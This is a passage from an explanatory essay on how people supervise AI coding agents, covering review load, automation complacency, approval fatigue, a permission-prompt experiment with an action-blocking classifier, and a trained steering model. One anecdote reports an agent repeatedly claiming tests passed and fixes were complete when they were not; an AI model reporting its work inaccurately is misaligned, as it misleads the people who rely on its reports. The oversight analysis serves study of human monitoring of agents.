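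### When review becomes the bottleneck

Delegating moves much of the person's work to the end of the task. By the illustration's figures, eight tasks delegated overnight would leave 160 minutes of review and 216 minutes of expected rework for the next day, more than six hours in total. In a company, some of that work may fall on colleagues who had no part in delegating the tasks.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the project. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

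Review didn't keep up with the company's pull requests, which grew to 3.1 times their earlier number while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written review comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, and approved roughly twice as many without comment. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took longer to merge than comparable ones by the same developer in the same month.

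He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes, although this measure would miss unnoticed faults and code that is hard to maintain. The developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and the study doesn't separate those who steered from those who delegated. It supports the narrower conclusion that people's capacity for careful review didn't grow with the amount of work to check. A person who delegates more should therefore plan for the review before starting the tasks.

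Claude Code spending per pull request also rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026. Monthly spending per developer rose from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level. The price of running an agent hardly matters at one task a day, but a company that delegates everything may notice it.

Some teams respond by dropping human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." This removes the 20 minutes of review in the illustration, but the 60% of results that miss the goal then go unnoticed until someone uses them. Dropping review therefore makes sense only where automatic checks can detect most of what people care about, which they can't do for the finance director's number.

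Steering spreads the review over the task. But if a colleague has to approve the final result, the analyst's check-ins save that colleague little time unless the analyst also passes on what they learned, such as which customers were doubtful and why.

### Doing the task yourself

Both approaches can be slower than working without the agent. An analyst who knows the payments table might write the query and check the answer in 25 minutes, compared with 42 and 57 minutes for the two approaches. Once the analyst has decided what "active" means, they may have done most of the thinking.

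In METR's first trial of this question, experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) studied people working on large, mature projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. They knew their projects so well that an assistant could help them only a little, and they had to explain a lot to it.

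METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial, and they took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the results suggest a speed-up but don't establish one.

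METR believes the true benefit is larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those it surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where agents help most. Neither trial compared steering with delegating, but together they suggest that working without AI was a serious alternative to both in early 2025 and has since become a weaker one.

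People are also bad at judging which option is faster. In a later survey report, METR (2026) notes that people in its first trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. Steering takes 26% less time than delegating in the illustration, and an error that large could easily hide the difference. An analyst who does the same kind of task every month should record how long the briefing, check-ins, review and rework take instead of relying on an impression.

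*Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, 2026) illustrates the case against using an agent. Meiklejohn was building a social app for live music, mostly with an agent, and asked it to redesign the festival pages. The agent reported that 543 tests had passed, and he merged the change. When he opened the site, the main image was a black rectangle and the cards on the index page didn't respond to clicks. He spent the next hour reporting faults in five messages, each sent after the agent had claimed the previous fix was complete. He eventually went back to the old version and had the agent rebuild the redesign, which took five pull requests in all.

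He had also written 52 automatic safeguards in two weeks, each in response to something the agent had done. In both weeks, about half of the failures he recorded were still cases where the agent claimed something worked but he found it didn't. He concludes that he would have spent less effort doing the redesign himself and writing his own blog post about it, which also took the agent several attempts.

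This is one person's estimate, and he continued partly because he wanted to learn about working this way. His account also doesn't show that steering is slow, because he delegated the redesign, merged it before looking at it properly, and then spent a long time repairing it. Clicking through one page early on would have revealed the dead cards before the agent had built the rest. But clicking through every page of every change takes a lot of time whenever it's done, and comparisons of prompting styles tend to leave that time out.

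Users can also do a single step themselves. A developer in Huang and colleagues' study preferred to edit the agent's code by hand to "save time in the long run", because they wouldn't have to explain everything again later. In Kumar and colleagues' study, developers succeeded on 79% of the issues where they wrote some code themselves and 33% of those where they wrote none. Developers may have found it easier to contribute to issues that were already going well, so the difference doesn't prove that writing code helped.

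### Several agents at once

If attention were the only limit, a person in the illustration could complete more tasks by steering than by delegating. An eight-hour day has room for about 11 steered tasks at 42 minutes each, or 8 delegated ones at 57. People often defend delegation because it lets one person run many agents, but running more agents doesn't give that person more attention, so rework that steering would have prevented becomes more of a burden.

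Steering, however, needs the analyst's attention at particular moments. An analyst who checks each agent every 22 minutes for 4 minutes spends 18% of their time on each, so five agents take about 91% of it before any briefing or final review. The analyst also has to remember which table each agent is using and what they last told it. If that adds three minutes to every check-in, steering is no longer faster, as in the single-task comparison. With delegation, the analyst can finish reviewing one result before opening the next.

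Running several agents also lowers *w*, because the analyst can work with the others when one loses time. At *w* = 0.1 and one wrong turn an hour, the best interval between checks is 69 minutes, and five agents would need about 29% of the analyst's time. An analyst with several agents should therefore check each one less often than an analyst with one, and should accept more discarded work as long as it is cheap and easy to undo.

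Steinberger runs between three and eight agents in parallel. Most people seem to run fewer. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* reports that 84% of the Claude Code users in its data ran one or two at a time. The figure excludes agents from other companies, so some of these users may have run more. In Huang and colleagues' survey of developers, 31 of 99 respondents had used several agents, 17 of them to work on tasks in parallel.

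Parallel work also makes claims about speed harder to check. Some developers in METR's second trial had trouble reporting how long a task took because they did something else while the agent worked. In a separate analysis, METR (2026) suggests that running more agents at once may raise the measured time savings from coding agents. METR treats those savings as an upper limit on the real benefit, partly because people use agents for tasks they would otherwise not have done.

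### Steering first and delegating later

Most of the decisions that only the analyst can make come up early, and much of the later work is repetitive, so they can steer until their check-ins stop producing corrections and then let the agent finish alone. In the illustration, if the first three check-ins find everything that all five would find, dropping the last two cuts the total from 42 minutes to 34. The saving disappears only if dropping them raises the chance of rework from 20% to about 38%.

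One check-in that finds no wrong turns isn't enough to show that the agent has understood the goal. An agent that still makes one wrong turn an hour on average has a 69% chance of making none in any 22-minute stretch between check-ins. The chance is 48% for two such stretches in a row, 33% for three, and about 16% for five.

The analyst can allow for this by gradually lengthening the gaps between check-ins. They could check after 10 minutes, then wait 20, 40 and 80, returning to 10 whenever they have to correct something. Over a four-hour task without corrections, this takes four check-ins and 16 minutes, while checking every 22 minutes takes about ten check-ins and 40 minutes.

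The kind of work the agent has done matters as much as the number of check-ins that needed no correction. If it has merged 1,000 records correctly and has 8,000 similar ones left, the analyst has good evidence that it will handle the rest correctly. They have much less evidence about the half-page summary for the finance director, because the agent hasn't written anything like it. When the agent moves to a new kind of work, the analyst should check in again soon after it starts.

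Before leaving the agent to work alone, the analyst should have it list the rules it inferred from the corrections, and then read the list. With nobody watching, a wrong rule, such as merging all records with the same registration number, will affect thousands of rows. The analyst can also give the agent a few test cases and tell it to stop if one fails. The final review will take longer than if the analyst had steered throughout, because nobody has seen the last part of the work.

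Sumner's port of Bun followed a similar pattern, with a small trial before the full run. A developer in Kumar and colleagues' study instead started by giving the agent the whole issue. He was pleased with the structure it produced, but then had to guide it closely when it needed to know more about the project. Starting this way can work well if the agent needs only a few minutes for a first draft, because the draft shows the person which decisions they have to make. It works less well for the customer table, where a first draft might delete rows.

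### Which tasks suit each approach

The strongest reason to delegate is that the person can state the goal and check the result quickly. Developers in Huang and colleagues' survey most often thought agents suitable for tasks of this kind. For small or simple tasks, 33 respondents said that agents were suitable and one disagreed. The counts were 26 and none for repetitive tasks, and 19 and two for writing tests. Far more respondents thought agents unsuitable than suitable for business logic and work that needs knowledge of the field (15 to two), and for work with existing or old code (17 to three).

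He and colleagues found a similar difference in output. After developers started using AI, their pull requests rose by about 44% in projects created since 2022 and by about 12% in older ones, though the 12% estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no change. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. Still, an old codebase, like the analyst's records, contains many decisions that nobody wrote down, and an agent working alone can easily miss them.

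Whether steering is faster depends on how the result will be judged, not only on how hard the task is. Someone can delegate a hard task if a reliable test will show whether it worked, but even an easy task may need steering if only they know what they like. A page layout suits steering because the person can judge each draft in seconds. But steering can still take too long on visual work. One developer in Huang and colleagues' study said he had tried about 30 times to get an animated banner right without success. He would probably have saved time by making it himself or accepting a simpler one after the third or fourth attempt.

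The best approach can differ for each part of the customer-table task.

| Part of the task | Approach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who counts as an active customer | Steer | The answer depends on what is in the records, and all the later work uses it |
| Merging thousands of records under a rule the analyst has already tested | Delegate | The work is repetitive, and a sample shows whether it went well |
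| Trying out four layouts for the chart | Delegate | The analyst can compare the results at a glance and throw three away |
| Correcting one customer's name | Do it yourself | Explaining the correction takes longer than making it |
| Writing the summary for the finance director | Steer, with one or two check-ins | The analyst will recognise the right emphasis more easily than they can describe it |
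| Emailing the inactive customers | Require approval first | Nobody can take back an email |

The same task may also belong in a different row next time. In the first month, the analyst steers because they don't yet know about the regional offices, free trials or duplicate firms. By the third month, they have a tested definition, a list of awkward customers and a saved set of instructions. If the tables haven't changed, the chance of rework may be well below the break-even point, so the analyst can start the agent before going home.

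## How well people supervise a working agent

Steering depends on the person noticing errors while there is still time to fix them and knowing, or being able to work out, what they want instead. Supporters of early delegation doubt that people watch well enough to justify the time it takes, and would rather rely on tests and one careful review. People who want the agent to ask questions may share this doubt, because a person can answer a question without having watched the agent work. Psychologists' research on how people oversee machines, which long predates AI agents, mostly supports this doubt, but data from coding agents is more mixed.

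### Older findings on automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that industrial plants leave their operators with two jobs that people do badly. Designers automate everything they can because they consider people unreliable, then rely on the operator to check that the automatic system is working and to take over when it isn't. Skills fade without practice, so someone who has only monitored a process for years may no longer control it well. Operators also need time to work out what the plant is doing before they can make good decisions. Similarly, an analyst who comes back from a meeting to an agent that has been running for an hour needs time to work out what it is doing before redirecting it.

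When a computer takes in more information than its operator can and decides faster, the operator can't check each decision as it happens, only judge whether the outcome seems acceptable. The analyst's agent may run dozens of queries in ten minutes. The analyst can tell whether "4,210 active customers" sounds about right, but the count based on log-ins does sound right, even if the analyst meant something else by "active."

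Watching is difficult even when the task is simple. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and report each time it jumped twice as far. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Bainbridge cited this line of research when she argued that nobody, however motivated, can stay attentive to a display on which little happens for much more than half an hour.

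People rarely have to watch a coding agent for half an hour without a break, because most turns in Claude Code last less than a minute. Only the longest turns test vigilance in Mackworth's sense, and those are getting longer. The 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

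For most turns, the greater risk is over-reliance, which means checking a system less than one should because it is usually right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people do two tasks by hand in a flight simulator while automation handled a third. People whose automation was consistently reliable noticed far fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. When people had only the automation to watch, they noticed nearly all of its failures. An analyst who answers emails while a dependable agent works is therefore poorly placed to catch its rare mistakes.

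*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports that people with a computerised aid often missed events that the aid failed to report, and often followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. People with the same instruments but no aid did better. An agent's closing message works like such an aid, because an analyst who reads "all checks pass" has less reason to open the table. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that experts and novices are both susceptible, and that neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent the problem.

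Steering an agent can be harder than the tasks in these experiments, because the participants knew what a fault looked like, while an analyst with an unsettled goal may have to recognise a fault they have never defined. It is easier in another respect, because the analyst can stop the agent and look at the table for as long as they like, whereas a pilot can't pause the aircraft to read its instruments.

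### Approving single actions and whole plans

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve because the agent asks so often. Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts at the time, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the commands. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless and useful, a careful reader will approve 97 too. To tell whether people are paying attention, researchers need to know which commands people should have refused.

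Anthropic therefore had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. When given the same commands, the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 89%. The published totals imply the following breakdown.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
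|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

For this kind of danger, asking a person as well as using the classifier would have added almost nothing. A tester and the classifier together would have stopped 943 of the commands, six more than the classifier alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That looks like fatigue, although the people who got through 50 prompts may also have been the quickest to click. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since more than four in five testers approved a dangerous command near the start. The testers were also working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, who could refuse considerably more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most prompts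 with the classifier, and no independent group seems to have repeated the experiment.

Some people approve an agent's commands because they don't understand them. In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, a journalist recalls that he often couldn't tell what Claude Code was about to do or why. He grew tired of approving commands and gave it blanket permission for many common ones. Fewer requests would have annoyed him less but wouldn't have helped him judge the ones that remained. He argues for other forms of supervision, such as giving the agent access only to the files it needs and reviewing its changes before using them.

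Anthropic reports that 62% of users had used a mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Willison agrees that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but points out that a classifier that stops 89% of dangerous commands still lets 11% through.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. Plans arrive less often and describe choices the person may have opinions about. An analyst can understand "Count customers by last log-in" even if they couldn't judge the query that does it. The higher rejection rate for plans is encouraging for steering, but it doesn't show how many bad plans people accepted. Some of the difference may also be because plans contain more to object to.

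A team could use the experiment's method to test its own reviewers. Airport security systems similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A colleague could add ten fake duplicate firms to a copy of the customer table before the analyst reviews it. If the analyst finds only four, they are probably missing many of the real duplicates too. The result also gives a better estimate of how much the agent can infer from the analyst's silence. If the analyst had a 13.6% chance of noticing an error, their silence would raise the agent's confidence in a reading only from 60% to about 63%.

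### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions to measure how much freedom people give agents and how this changes with experience. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this share exceeded 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often; Blockchain News reports interruptions in about 9% of their turns, compared with about 5% for new users.

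Supporters of steering can interpret this as skill. In their view, people learn that checking every command is a poor use of attention, so they follow the work more loosely and step in when it seems to be going in the wrong direction. Bainbridge expected something similar of operators who can't keep up with a computer's individual decisions.

The same figures could mean that experienced users object less. Someone who approves actions one by one can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, while someone who approves everything automatically has to interrupt it. If five actions in a turn need approval and the person refuses each with a probability of 3%, they will refuse at least one in about 14% of turns, not counting interruptions. A rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% wouldn't make up for losing those refusals. The five actions are an assumption, and many refusals concern safety more than the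 goal, but a study would have to count refusals and interruptions together to find out whether experienced users object less.

Other differences between the groups make the comparison harder to interpret. Experienced users may give the agent longer tasks, which leave more time to interrupt, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start. Claude Code required manual approval by default during the study. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reposted by the Greek Courier, says some of the shift may come from users changing that setting as they learn what the agent can do and want it to be more independent. The figures also can't show whether people interrupted in time or how many mistakes they let pass.

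The agent starts many of the exchanges itself. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls are to do* reports that Claude asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. A person who doesn't interrupt the agent may therefore still be communicating with it. But this count leaves out the times when the agent didn't realise it should ask.

### Knowing enough to steer

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), gives a better idea of who decides what. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the important decisions and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished. They made only about 20% of the execution decisions,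 such as which files to change and what code to write.

When a goal is underspecified, an execution decision can also settle what the goal means, which complicates this seemingly sensible division of labour between a person who sets the goal and an agent that carries it out. The model would probably class the choice between a log-in column and a payments table as a decision about what code to write, so the analyst could make every planning decision in the session and still get the wrong count.

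The model also rated each person's expertise at the task, from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or the other way round. Each prompt from a novice led to about five actions, and each from an expert to about 12. This raw comparison exaggerates the effect of expertise. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation and other differences, each step up the five-point scale was associated with about 9% more actions, or 41% more from novice to expert.

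Success rose with expertise too. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a model judged that the person had achieved their aim and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests or saved code. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people at intermediate level or above. Under a looser standard that also counted partial success, the figures were 77% and about 91%.

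The gap also appeared in sessions where something had gone wrong, when steering should matter most. Experts turned 15% of these sessions into verified successes, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up with no code written in 19% of these sessions, while the other groups did so in 5% to 7%.

These results fit the idea that people who know the subject steer better, but models assigned both ratings from the same transcripts. Someone whose session goes smoothly has more chances to write precise follow-up requests and look like an expert. The expertise rating also depends partly on who corrects whom, so it includes some of the steering it might help explain. Anthropic compared sessions of similar type and value, which rules out some alternative explanations, but it couldn't observe whether anyone used the sessions' output afterwards.

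The most useful finding for the analyst is that someone can be an expert without knowing how to program. Anthropic's example is an accountant who has never used Python but tells Claude which rules a script must enforce and catches the month-end case it handles wrongly. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other jobs. The analyst has to know the customers to notice that a firm on the list cancelled last spring, but can leave the query language to the agent.

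Bainbridge's concern about fading skills also applies here. An analyst who has spent years reading payment records recognises Hollis as a former customer, but a successor who has only received the agent's finished counts may not, even after approving dozens of them.

### When the agent's work shapes the goal

A person can also miss a decision the AI made because they think they made it themselves. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, tried to trace where a task's requirements come from in 638 conversations with chat assistants about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Their system, CoTrace, uses models to extract each requirement, identify who introduced it and search for earlier messages that influenced it.

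People did most of the work of shaping the goal, and the assistants contributed between 11% and 26%, depending on the kind of task. The assistants rarely set the overall direction but contributed more as requirements became more detailed. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did. An analyst is therefore likely to recognise the broad goal as their own, even though many of the more specific definitions come from the model.

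The assistant also influenced users, in a way that supports steering. Kim and colleagues examined a small sample of requirements that users had stated after some influence from the assistant. In 60% of cases, the user had stated a new requirement in response to a draft or other work the assistant had produced. People seem to work out what they want by looking at unfinished work.

Agents appeared to shape goals less than chat assistants. In logs from an agent system, models introduced between 5% and 18% of the requirements, compared with 33% to 47% in chats about similar tasks. Because the agent and chat logs came from different models and users, Kim and colleagues also ran simulations in which they changed only one rule. When the model had to send a message before every tool call, its share of the requirements rose from about 25% to 43%. Without that rule, it mostly acted first and reported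 afterwards. CoTrace looks for requirements in the conversation, so it may miss choices the agent makes silently. Agents may therefore make just as many decisions as chat assistants but announce fewer of them.

When the simulated user gave only loose hints, the model's share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70%. The number of extra requirements had almost no correlation with the quality of the output.

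Kim and colleagues showed ten people an analysis of their own travel-planning conversations. Nine said that it revealed something they hadn't noticed. One agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Participants' rating of how much of the work they had carried out fell by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. When rating who had shaped the goal, some gave the model more credit and others less, and on average they gave it slightly less. The study shows that people misjudge their part in the process, but not that they generally mistake the model's goals for their own. The scores on the screen may have influenced participants' answers.

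Someone who agrees with an agent's result may have discovered a preference by seeing it, or may have accepted whatever the agent built. Suppose the agent's list shows Northgate's three offices as one customer, and the analyst thinks that looks right. The analyst has discovered a preference if they would have objected to seeing three customers, but has only accepted the agent's choice if three would have seemed equally natural. They can't tell which from the feeling of agreement, because they have seen only one version.

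People can give reasons for a choice they didn't make. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. People missed most of the swaps and explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. An analyst could likewise give good reasons for a definition that came from the agent, so having reasons doesn't show that the definition is what the analyst wanted.

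A better test is to compare alternatives before knowing which one the agent used. The analyst can ask for both ways of counting Northgate, without the totals, since a higher total might make one more appealing. They can then try the chosen rule on a new case, such as a franchise whose 12 branches have separate owners. If they wouldn't defend the rule's answer to the finance director, they haven't yet found the rule they want.

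This takes too long to do for every choice, and for many it isn't worth doing. If the analyst doesn't care about the colours in a chart, accepting the agent's colours saves time. The difference between discovering and accepting matters when other people will rely on the decision and may ask who made it.

Steering and early delegation both expose the person to this influence. A person who steers sees the agent's version of the goal repeatedly from early on, and may gradually come to accept it through small agreements. If they delegate instead, they see it only once, in a finished table. Redoing the table would take effort, which gives them a strong reason to decide it was what they wanted all along.

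### Making the work easier to check

Several research groups have tried to help people supervise agents by changing what the supervisor sees. *PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that operate ordinary software through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. Plover keeps the agent's plan on the screen as a list of steps. Completed steps stay fixed, and the person can edit the remaining ones, write an instruction or draw on a screenshot to show what they mean. Plover then proposes a revised plan, highlights the changes and waits for approval.

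Plover also automatically marks a step as failed and suggests another if the agent keeps repeating the same actions and the screen hardly changes. Most of the six people in an early study had found it hard to tell whether the agent was making progress, so this check automates monitoring that people do poorly. It wouldn't detect an agent that was making steady progress towards the wrong count.

Venkatesan and colleagues tested repairs on 38 computer tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had previously failed. Plover's agent first attempted them alone and fell short on 26. It then retried those 26 while the paper's first author intervened, an average of 2.04 times per task. The result improved on 23 tasks, including 17 complete successes. Each intervention took less than half a minute and relied only on what was visible on the screen.

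The first author knew both the system and the tasks, and the paper treats the results as an upper bound on what people could repair. The agent also made no second attempt without help. It might have done better on some of the 26 tasks anyway, since it had just completed 12 tasks from a set chosen for earlier failures. Still, the experiment shows that a short correction can rescue many failed tasks when the person already knows what is wrong.

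Other work tests whether people can find out what is wrong. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents. The users distrusted the agents' summaries of their own work, and found that logs listed errors but not their causes. The researchers then built VibeTrace, which draws the agent's actions as a branching diagram. Failed actions appear in red, and clicking any action opens its details.

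Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about recordings of real sessions, such as what the agent had done or why something had failed. Each used VibeTrace's diagram for half the questions and an ordinary text log for the rest. With the diagram, they answered 95% correctly and took an average of 44 seconds, compared with 76% and 99.7 seconds with the log. If check-ins became that much quicker, the analyst could check in more often.

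However, the participants were answering questions about finished recordings, so they knew there was something to find. A person supervising a live agent doesn't know that. The red markings also point to actions that failed, but a query that counts the wrong customers runs without an error. When the goal is unsettled, highlighting the agent's choices would help more than highlighting its errors. The display could mark where the agent picked the log-in column and show the payments table as the alternative.

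VibeTrace also lets the person go back to an earlier action and continue from there on a new branch. Eight experienced users tried this and other features on two set tasks, and some also tried them on their own projects. One had asked for a meal suggestion app and disliked the visual style the agent had chosen without asking. He returned to the point just before it began building and told it to settle the design first. The agent kept the agreed list of features and asked him about the style. VibeTrace then turned his correction into a standing instruction, which led the agent to ask about design at the start of a later project. He learned what to specify by seeing a result, but we can't tell from one example how often people use the feature well.

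### A model that steers in the person's place

Bainbridge thought that if people can't watch for rare faults, an automatic alarm has to do it. She then asked who would notice when the alarm stopped working properly. The same question applies to a recent proposal to have a second model watch the agent and correct it.

In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to supervise an agent that answers questions by searching for information. Such agents often keep researching something they have already found instead of moving on. After each step, the steering model quickly estimates whether a message could make a difference. If the estimate is high enough, it reasons at greater length and writes one.

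To train it, they stopped the agent at various points, tried several messages at each, and let the agent finish. Let *b* be the average score when the agent continues without a message, *R*ⱼ the average score after message *j*, and *G* the number of messages tried. The priority of intervening at that point is:

(1/*G*) × Σ |*R*ⱼ − *b*|

Suppose the agent would score 0.4 without help, and three different messages would lead to scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. The priority is the average size of the change, (0.3 + 0 + 0.3)/3, or 0.2. The harmful message counts as well as the helpful one because the priority measures how much a message could change the score at that moment, in either direction. Another part of the training teaches the model which message to send by rewarding messages that lead to a score above the average of all four outcomes, including the one without a message. That average is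 0.4 here, so only the first message earns a reward.

Shen and colleagues tested this on seven sets of questions and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely its words matched a reference answer. They also tested a system of five agents that pass work to each other, in which the steering model could add advice or send work back.

| System | No steering | Untrained steering model | Trained steering model |
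|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, about one intervention per task | 42.7 | 44.5 | 49.4 |
| Five agents, intervening on about a quarter of turns | 42.5 | 41.4 | 46.4 |
| Five agents, intervening at every handover | 42.5 | 35.3 | 47.8 |

The trained model raised the single agent's score by 6.66 points with an average of 0.93 interventions per task. Without training, the same model added only 1.84 points, and it made the five-agent system worse. When it intervened at every handover, the system took 24.1 turns per task instead of 9.2. Frequent correction can therefore do harm when the supervisor doesn't know which moments matter. People may do better or worse than an untrained model, but there is no obvious reason they would avoid this problem.

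Shen and colleagues also trained the model to plan beforehand or to check the answer afterwards. Neither helped as much as steering, which had an average score of 49, compared with about 46 for planning and 45 for checking. This is direct evidence for intervening during the work, at least for small models answering search questions. The agent had about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Current agents are far larger and may stray less often.

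The steering model learned from questions with known answers, so its goal was always clear, but the analyst's task has no reference answer to learn from. A steering model given only the original brief has to interpret "active customers" itself, and if it resembles the agent, it may also choose log-ins as the measure. It would then keep the agent using the wrong measure, and the analyst would have even less reason to check.

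A different conflict arises when the analyst changes their mind. If the analyst tells the agent to count firms instead of contracts, but the steering model still has the old definition, the model will treat the correction as drift and may try to reverse it. The analyst would have to update both the agent and the steering model. The steering model would also need instructions on whether the finance director can overrule the analyst, and whether a company rule can overrule them both.

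The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode already involves a limited version of this choice. It gives priority to the user's instructions by treating anything the agent decides for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. But Anthropic wrote the default list of actions to block, and users and company administrators can add to it. These rules can coexist because they mostly forbid damage that nobody wants. A model that steered the agent towards a particular definition of a customer would have to favour one person's view, and the analyst would need to know whose before leaving the model to supervise.
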